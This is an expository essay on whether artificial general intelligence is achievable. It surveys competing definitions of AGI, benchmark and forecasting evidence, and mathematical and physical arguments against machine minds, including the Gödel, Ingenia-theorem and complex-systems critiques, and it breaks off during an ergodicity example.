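# Whether general artificial intelligence is achievable, and what the future looks like without transformative AI

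## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about whether such a system already exists, will exist soon, or can exist at all. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the term in the early 2000s to a group that needed a book title, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*, 2026). By then people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs and spam filters, and the group wanted a name for the older goal of building a machine with the whole range of human intelligence.

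People who doubt that engineers can build AGI often also doubt that it would change the world very much. Someone who expects the next century to resemble the last one may hold either doubt, and the evidence for the two has little in common.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society or economic growth at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the think tank RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that later forecasters often turned the definition into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The definition concerns AI's effects and doesn't require general ability, so a collection of narrow systems could in theory meet it, while a general system that nobody could afford to run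 would not.

Two more terms come from the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

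The respondents' combined forecast put an even chance of HLMI at 2047 and an even chance of full automation at 2116, although the two are nearly the same by definition, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggest that the wording may have affected the answers, or that respondents who read "occupation" pictured physical work, or firms actually adopting the machines, whatever the instruction said. A date for "human-level AI" means very little until one knows which question respondents were answering. The abbreviation HLMI is ambiguous too, because Sarma and colleagues also give an older definition that is much easier to meet, under which a machine need only do most human professions as well as a typical person.

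### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. A week later, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

If generality is all that counts, Astra passes easily, and so did models several years older. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes this view in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He argues that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general, though barely articulate, because users could ask them almost anything. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, that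 existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

OpenAI's charter sets a different bar: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) reports. Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes as closer to real office processes. These benchmarks don't measure how much of the economy's work Astra can do, so the scores cannot settle whether it meets OpenAI's bar, but the AutomationBench result gives some reason to doubt that it outperforms humans at "most" of that work.

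Reliability matters too, and a definition of AGI that sets no failure rate leaves it out. The psychologist Gary Marcus includes it, defining AGI as flexible and general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Few employers would keep a person who failed half of all day-long assignments. 虎嗅网 reports that the time Astra can work independently falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent.

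Some criteria for general AI also require a body. One of Marcus's proposed tests is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotic skills in its definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the Metaculus definition too strict because it includes those skills, and too lax because it has no condition about long projects or new scientific insight.

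The definitions also differ on cost. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts and forecasters, counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale and beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* adds that running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A machine that outdid every professional at three times their pay would meet the panel's definition but fail the HLMI one. At six times their pay it would fail both, but it would still count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which has no price condition.

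It is not even obvious what counts as part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. In the same weeks, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The proof is strong evidence about what AI can do but weaker evidence about Astra, because a more capable internal model produced it and Astra formalised and checked it.

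Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, made this kind of comparison formally. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the performance-based family. Under the economic family, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and some of that evidence is out of date. The best entry in a 2025 competition on an earlier ARC test reached 24 percent, far below Astra's scores on the later one. This does not affect his general point that people who mean different things by "AGI" will not come to agree just because a model improves.

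### Capability, adoption, transformation

Much of the remaining confusion is about which stage a prediction refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

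It is unclear how long the gaps will last. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. That is a reason to expect a delay with AI, but we can't use it to calculate how long the delay will be. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment, so the delay could be shorter.

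### Five claims

People who doubt that AI will remake the world usually make one of five claims: that AGI is impossible in principle; that it is possible, but not by known methods or at a bearable cost; that it is possible but decades or centuries away; that it will arrive without transforming society; or that it is possible, but law, war or collapse will prevent it.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that AGI is impossible. They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour no obtainable mathematical model can capture, so no computer can reproduce it. They say nobody can get the equations and starting state of a brain's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable if someone had them. This is a claim about what scientists can find out, so it is closer to the doubts about method than the word "impossible"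 suggests. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, also calls AGI with human-level cognition "impossible" in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun objects to the method: he regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. In November 2026 he repeated an argument that compares the data a language model and a child take in, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text about a word long) at roughly three bytes each, or around 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also adds up to around 100 terabytes.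 He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear what it proves. The number of bytes in a stream does not measure how much there is to learn from it, and people born blind grow up intelligent without visual data. Developers train many current models on both images and text, so LeCun could be right about text and the industry could still achieve general AI.

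Many survey respondents think AGI is possible but distant. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects this to happen in 2050 if it does.

According to 吴, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to arrive and to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to find the turning point afterwards. Arvind Narayanan is often grouped with him, with some justification, since Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which he and Sayash Kapoor first set out their position, counts electricity as a "normal" technology, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses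 to AI*, explicitly call advanced AI transformative. They disagree with the AI companies about pace, which they think depends mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. That is a much weaker claim than "society will not be transformed", and it would be wrong to attribute the stronger claim to them.

More people campaign for prevention than forecast it. The Future of Life Institute coordinated an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one new wave of safety alarm every year since. Sarma and colleagues list regulation, public backlash and tighter credit among the things that could cause a long stagnation, but they do not develop that scenario further.

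### Why the evidence does not add up to one pile

Each of the five claims leads to a future without transformative AI, though most of them need a further assumption. If AGI never comes, or comes very late, AI short of AGI must also fail to transform the world. A ban on AGI needs the same assumption, unless it also holds back these weaker systems.

Nor do the arguments reinforce one another. LeCun is trying to build what Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can build, and Karpathy's smooth curve needs AGI to turn up. A reader who comes across several sceptics and feels more sceptical with each one is partly counting votes that cancel. For any given date, the sum is this:

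P(no transformation) = P(no AGI) × P(no transformation if no AGI) + P(AGI) × P(no transformation despite AGI)

Evidence about one of these terms may not bear on the others. Landgrebe and Smith discuss contaminated and badly built benchmarks at length, but say that these flaws don't vindicate their thesis, because their claim is "modal and universal" while the failures of particular tests are contingent. Similarly, flat productivity figures in 2035 would be consistent with either slow adoption of very capable machines or machines that were not very capable.

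| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible in principle | Mathematical proof; arguments about brains and computation | One working system |
| Known methods or bearable budgets will not reach it | Tests of existing systems; trends in energy, data, money and compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running AI) | AGI from known methods at a price customers will pay |
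| It is decades or centuries away | Expert surveys; forecasters' track records; extrapolated trends | Early arrival |
| It arrives without transforming society | Data on productivity, employment and growth; the history of earlier technologies | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Law, war or collapse prevents it | Legislation, treaties, conflicts, credit conditions, public opinion | Continued development in spite of them |

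### What "never" would take

A single machine with general intelligence would refute the claim that such a machine will never be built, but no amount of waiting would confirm the claim, so most of the evidence can only shift probabilities.

An example with invented numbers shows how slowly the absence of AGI should change someone's view of whether it is possible. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to AGI being impossible, and thinks that if it is possible, it has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year. Twenty-five years without AGI should raise the 10 percent to about 19 percent, and a hundred years should raise it to about 70 percent. If they instead put the yearly chance at 0.3 percent, a hundred years without AGI should raise the 10 percent to only about 13 percent. People who always thought AGI was far off therefore learn almost nothing from its absence, which is one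 reason the disagreement over whether it is possible can last so long.

It is also hard to say when AGI has arrived, because there is no generally accepted test for it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in abilities, schooling and access to tools. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem by asking its members to predict when most of them will agree that AGI exists. This gives forecasters a question that can be scored, but the question is now about the panel's opinions.

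A proof is the exception. If someone proved that no computer could do what a human mind does, that would settle the question without further waiting, despite decades of rising test scores. But the proof would apply only to machines and minds that satisfy its premises, so most of the dispute is about the premises.

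## Mathematical arguments that computers cannot match human thought

Attempts to prove mathematically that computers cannot match human thought draw mostly on logic and complexity theory. In logic, Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what any fixed set of rules can prove. Complexity theory studies how fast the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

### The Gödel argument

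A formal system is a set of axioms plus mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that for any formal system F strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F did prove G(F), it would also prove that such a proof exists, which is the opposite of G(F). So if F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it cannot prove G(F), which makes G(F) true.

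The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose a computer could prove everything that a human mathematician can prove, and nothing else.
2. The computer follows fixed rules, so its results are the theorems of some formal system F.
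3. The mathematician reasons soundly, so F is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G(F).
5. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
6. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the computer cannot, which contradicts step 1.

The argument applies to any computer, so Lucas concluded that no machine could be a complete model of a mind. The argument is still in use. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) puts it first among the challenges to the view that minds are computers, and Bui's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) draws on it to argue against neural networks as a route to AGI.

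The problem is in step 5. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that small systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, are consistent. But the F in this argument would have to capture everything the mathematician could ever prove, and it might be far too long for anyone to read. Feeling sure of one's own reasoning is not enough either. Gottlob Frege felt sure of the axioms on which he had based arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

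Gödel also proved that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. So if mathematicians were machines, they could not prove that their own reasoning was consistent, and they seem unable to.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) traces this objection to Alan Turing, who discussed the mathematical case against thinking machines in 1950, eleven years before Lucas's paper. Turing accepted that any particular machine will be unable to answer some questions correctly. But he replied that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers themselves. He added that someone who finds a question one machine gets wrong has not beaten all machines, because another machine might get it right.

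The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a simpler reply in 1962. His example is a sentence which states that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. This hardly shows that they have a mental power he lacks.

In 1994 Penrose tried to avoid the problem. He imagined a mathematician who becomes convinced that she is F. Because she trusts her own reasoning, she also trusts F′, the larger system formed by adding the assumption "I am F" to F. She therefore accepts G(F′), which F′ cannot prove. But F′ was supposed to contain everything she could work out on that assumption, so she cannot be F. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from her certainty that she is sound. That certainty leads to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine, so the contradiction is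 not evidence against her being one.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result, that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

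The main example is a system A that judges whether computer programs always finish running. A "Gödel program" takes as input a program P and a record of A's operation. If the record is authentic and shows A concluding that P always finishes, the Gödel program runs P on this same input and returns something different from what P returns. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, the Gödel program always finishes, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved. But A can never approve the Gödel program. If it did, the Gödel program could be given itself and the record of that approval as input, and its output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. People who trust A can therefore prove that the Gödel program always finishes, while A cannot give an answer.

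These people's only advantage over A is that they assume A is accurate, which they have not proved. If A is inaccurate, their proof fails. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition is also much stricter than AGI requires. A system that matched skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, but gave no answer about its own Gödel program, would fail their definition and still be AGI.

The same goes for Lucas's argument. Even if it were valid, it would show only that computers fail on Gödel sentences. Extending it to ordinary work requires Penrose's further claim that mathematical understanding in general depends on something no computer can do.

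AI proofs of open problems count against that further claim, because computers now find proofs that experts had looked for and missed. They don't refute the Gödel argument itself. Lean, a program that tests every step of a proof against a fixed logic, has verified many of them, so the theorems are provable in a formal system, and Lucas never denied that a machine could prove such theorems. Steps 2 and 3 are also of doubtful relevance to a language model, because it makes mistakes and sometimes contradicts itself, and Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent system can assert. A model can also say that Lean's logic is probably consistent and that the Gödel sentence for that logic is therefore probably true. It would have much the same evidence as a human mathematician, which is that nobody has found a contradiction yet.

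### The Ingenia theorem

The best-known recent attempt at a proof is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). It grants that human thought is a form of computation but claims that engineers could never find the right computation in practice.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³, and intractable otherwise. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable, but nobody has proved it. Whether they are right is the P versus NP question.

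Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and the behaviours that humans show in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than some limit K, such that

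Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes at most n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Ingenia's algorithm only has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia doesn't have to find such an algorithm every time, and her chance of finding one may shrink in the same way.

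Van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to show that she cannot meet even this seemingly low standard in polynomial time. The input is a set of samples, each pairing a string of n bits with a single bit. It is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that problems of this kind are NP-hard.

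The link between the two problems is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating the strings as "situations" and the single bits as "behaviours".
3. Run M many times, test each algorithm it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
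5. With high probability this gives the right answer in polynomial time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M cannot exist.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single human capacity such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" that are wrong in exponentially many situations, and argue that people find them human-like only because the tests are too lenient. That last claim makes the conclusion hard to test, since its defenders can attribute any good result to a lenient test.

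### What the proof leaves out

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap between the theorem and the conclusion. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The proof therefore shows that no tractable method can learn *every* such distribution, which researchers had known in broad terms since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn. A method could work on human data and still fail on the strange data that make Perfect-vs-Chance difficult.

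*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about humans, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout and conclude that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have classified them accurately since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that computers cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

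The argument rests on a confusion between the hardest cases of a problem and the case someone actually has to solve. The NP-hard puzzle 3-SAT consists of a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Ten switches allow 1,024 settings, and a few hundred allow more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

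If each rule involves only two switches, the puzzle is called 2-SAT and is easy to solve. Suppose a rule requires A or B to be on. Turning A off then forces B on, which may force a third switch, and so on. If this causes no contradiction, those switches can stay where they are. If it does, A has to be on, and if that also leads to a contradiction, the puzzle has no solution. With three switches to a rule, when one doesn't satisfy the rule, there is still a choice between the other two, and these choices multiply.

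A particular puzzle can therefore be easy even if it belongs to an NP-hard family. Van Rooij and colleagues have not shown whether learning human behaviour is like a hard 3-SAT puzzle or like 2-SAT.

They say that Ingenia's problem must be easier than the real one because they gave her perfect data and a low bar, which would make their result a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works on any data at all. Van Rooij had stressed online that D is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy replies that this rules out very little, because it still allows, for example, "human" text that no human would produce.

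One possible repair to the proof is to argue that human behaviour already contains the hard cases, because people can carry out almost any algorithm. For example, a person with enough paper could compute a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed to be very hard to reverse. Guerzhoy answers that if the training data include the person's written steps, or a program for the same calculation, the learning problem may become easy. If the data include neither, the problem becomes artificial. Neither a machine nor a human could learn to predict messages that someone enciphers with a secret random key.

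A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions built into a learning method before it sees any data. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but no learner has to handle all possible problems. Convolutional neural networks, which did well on ImageNet early on, are built to treat nearby pixels as related and to look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. This built-in preference for some patterns over others, called an inductive bias, suits photographs. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that engineers can't find a bias that suits the whole of human behaviour, not that anyone has found one.

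Children are some evidence that a suitable bias exists. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then every child is a computational system that learns to behave like a human from limited experience. They could reply that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that bias. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues that if producing creatures with human language is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This doesn't quite follow, because intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem, and evolution only had to succeed at one size, though the same is true of engineers trying to build a human-like AI.

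*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026, with "intractable" in place of "impossible" in the title. I think "unproven" describes the Ingenia conclusion better than either word.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even when a problem is NP-hard, that now suggests less than it used to about how many steps it takes to solve. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. It holds that, for some constant c greater than 1, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about cⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. By 2026 researchers had reduced the base from 2 to about 1.307, so a puzzle with 100 switches would take roughly 400 billion steps instead of 10³⁰. But the growth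 was still exponential, and most of them expected it to remain so.

Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that on 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had refuted the hypothesis. The new algorithms are subexponential, meaning that for every c greater than 1, they take fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough. OpenAI verified its result in Lean and asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the outside effort to understand and present it. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and that the team wrote a clearer one before publication.

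*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation does not show that P equals NP. A running time of 2^√n steps, for instance, is subexponential but still grows faster than any polynomial. NP-hard problems may therefore still be intractable, and the refutation does not weaken the Ingenia theorem as a statement about polynomial time. It does remove the usual reason for reading "NP-hard" as "takes exponential time". Some NP-hard problems may still take that long, but anyone who claims this about a particular problem now needs a reason specific to it.

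The new algorithms are of no use to engineers for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the version with the best bound tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could ever store such a puzzle. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

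So a hypothesis about how the required computation grows with problem size turned out to be false, but this changed nothing for any puzzle small enough to fit in a computer. That is a problem for arguments like van Rooij's, which use this kind of growth to draw conclusions about what engineers can build in the next few decades. Those conclusions would require showing that the computation is already infeasible for problems the size of real human situations, and the Ingenia theorem includes no such calculation.

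### Are open problems inherently hard for machines?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024), the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo use complexity theory to defend the more modest claim that settling open questions in mathematics will remain hard even with AI.

Dean and Naibo treat the search for proofs as the general problem of deciding whether any given statement follows from the accepted axioms. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every statement. Even much weaker theories can be too hard to decide in practice. An algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers that involves addition without multiplication, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the statement's length. Dean and Naibo infer that finding proofs is inherently difficult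 for any computer that people could build.

The obvious objection is that mathematicians want to settle particular statements, which might be easier than deciding every statement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously. They accept that enough successes by machines could make their argument obsolete, and explain why the successes so far did not count for much.

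Dean and Naibo looked at three results found by computer: a 1996 proof about Boolean algebras, a 2016 result about colouring whole numbers, and a 2024 improvement on cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. They argue that the computer found each answer by a form of brute force. This worked because the statements were equivalent to ones of the form "there is a number n with a given property", where a computer can check the property. If such a statement is true, a long enough search will confirm it. Most famous conjectures have the form "for all n" or something more complicated. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and no amount of checking even numbers would prove it. As far as Dean and Naibo knew, no machine had settled a significant question of this kind.

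By December 2026, machines had proved results that checking examples could not have established. One was the refutation of ETH, which is a claim about how an algorithm performs on every possible puzzle. Dean and Naibo describe the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as equivalent to a "for all n" statement, and a proof found with AI followed in November. Their list of significant open questions also included the Navier–Stokes problem, on which OpenAI disclosed a proof this year.

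Dean and Naibo thought that a future success might turn out on inspection to be more brute force, which would leave their argument intact. Whether a statement has a proof is itself a "there is" question, so a machine could in principle find any proof by searching through all possible ones. But they describe brute force as a search that ignores the mathematical content of the question and produces proofs too long to survey, often terabytes in size. The ETH proof was hard to read, but a small team could rewrite it for other people to follow.

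The theorems behind these arguments still hold, and no machine will decide every mathematical statement. The weak premise is that the difficulty of this general problem is a good guide to the difficulty of the questions mathematicians actually ask. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, but evidence from 2026 counts against it. Neither people nor machines have solved some of those questions, including P versus NP.

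Even if Dean and Naibo were right, that would not show that people can do mathematics that machines can't. They argue that open questions are hard for computers and humans for the same reason, and a machine only has to match humans to count as AGI. Complexity theory or Gödel's theorems would give people an advantage only if the brain could do something that no ordinary computer can. Penrose accepts this. As Guerzhoy notes, he suggests that thought may be some kind of computational process that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could not carry out. Penrose looks for that process in the physics of the brain.

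## Whether a computer can match what a living brain does

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that the non-computable part of thought takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, through quantum effects that no ordinary computer could reproduce. Most physicists and neuroscientists doubt it. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states would collapse within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff disputes Tegmark's figure.

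Even Penrose thinks the brain is a physical object, though, and the simplest argument for AGI requires only that. Brains are physical and generally intelligent, so a physical object can be generally intelligent. This leaves open whether people can build such an object, and whether a computer can be one.

### The brain as an existence proof

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two versions of this argument. In both, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" means within centuries. The emulation version runs:

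1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. If people emulate the brain, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

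The evolutionary version is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution could do that without any foresight, people will be able to do it before long.
3. So, with the same exceptions, there will be AI before long.

Someone who believes that a non-physical mind steers the brain can deny that the brain is a machine. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical changes what neurons do in ways that nobody could imitate. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. Behaviour is also what matters for AGI, which is defined by the work a system can do. If thought depends on exotic quantum processes, as Penrose proposes,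 engineers could try to build a device that uses them. Such a device would still be artificial, though not an ordinary computer.

The evolutionary version of the argument is weak because evolution may have produced intelligence by luck. Everyone who thinks about the question lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rare such planets are, so its success here doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce. The process may also have required a history too long and intricate for anyone to repeat. The argument gives a good reason to think that intelligence doesn't require a miracle, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how hard intelligence is to engineer.

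### From physics to computation

The argument that a computer can match what a brain does usually rests on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In 1936, Church and Turing proposed that a Turing machine can compute anything that an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch extended this into the principle that a universal computing machine, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system.

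Deutsch showed that a classical computer cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, and he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can. A classical computer can still approximate a quantum system as closely as anyone likes, though the computation required may grow exponentially with the size of the system. If Tegmark is right about the brain, an ordinary computer could simulate it while ignoring most of the quantum detail.

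The argument from physics is that the brain is a finite physical system that evolves according to physical laws, so some computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith present this argument but reject it, for reasons that depend on a theory about which systems people can model.

### Systems without usable models

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so the disagreement isn't about souls. They divide systems into logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and complex systems, such as organisms, economies and the climate. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) lists the seven features their book uses to identify a complex system. Such a system changes its parts and boundaries over time, has elements that interact in different ways, has several physical forces acting in it at once, draws energy from outside, and depends on context.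 It is also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow into large ones, and non-ergodic.

Computers only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith therefore think faster hardware will not help as long as nobody can model the system behind human intelligence.

Most of the formal work in their 2026 paper concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. In a non-ergodic process the two can differ, so past data may mislead. They use an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The two factors average 1.05, which suggests growth of 5 percent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake after two rounds, so the typical player loses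 about 5 percent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

If each person in a large crowd starts with $100, then after two rounds about a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is about $110, although three quarters of the players have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is over $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts, but the typical player has about 52 cents and only about one in seven is ahead.

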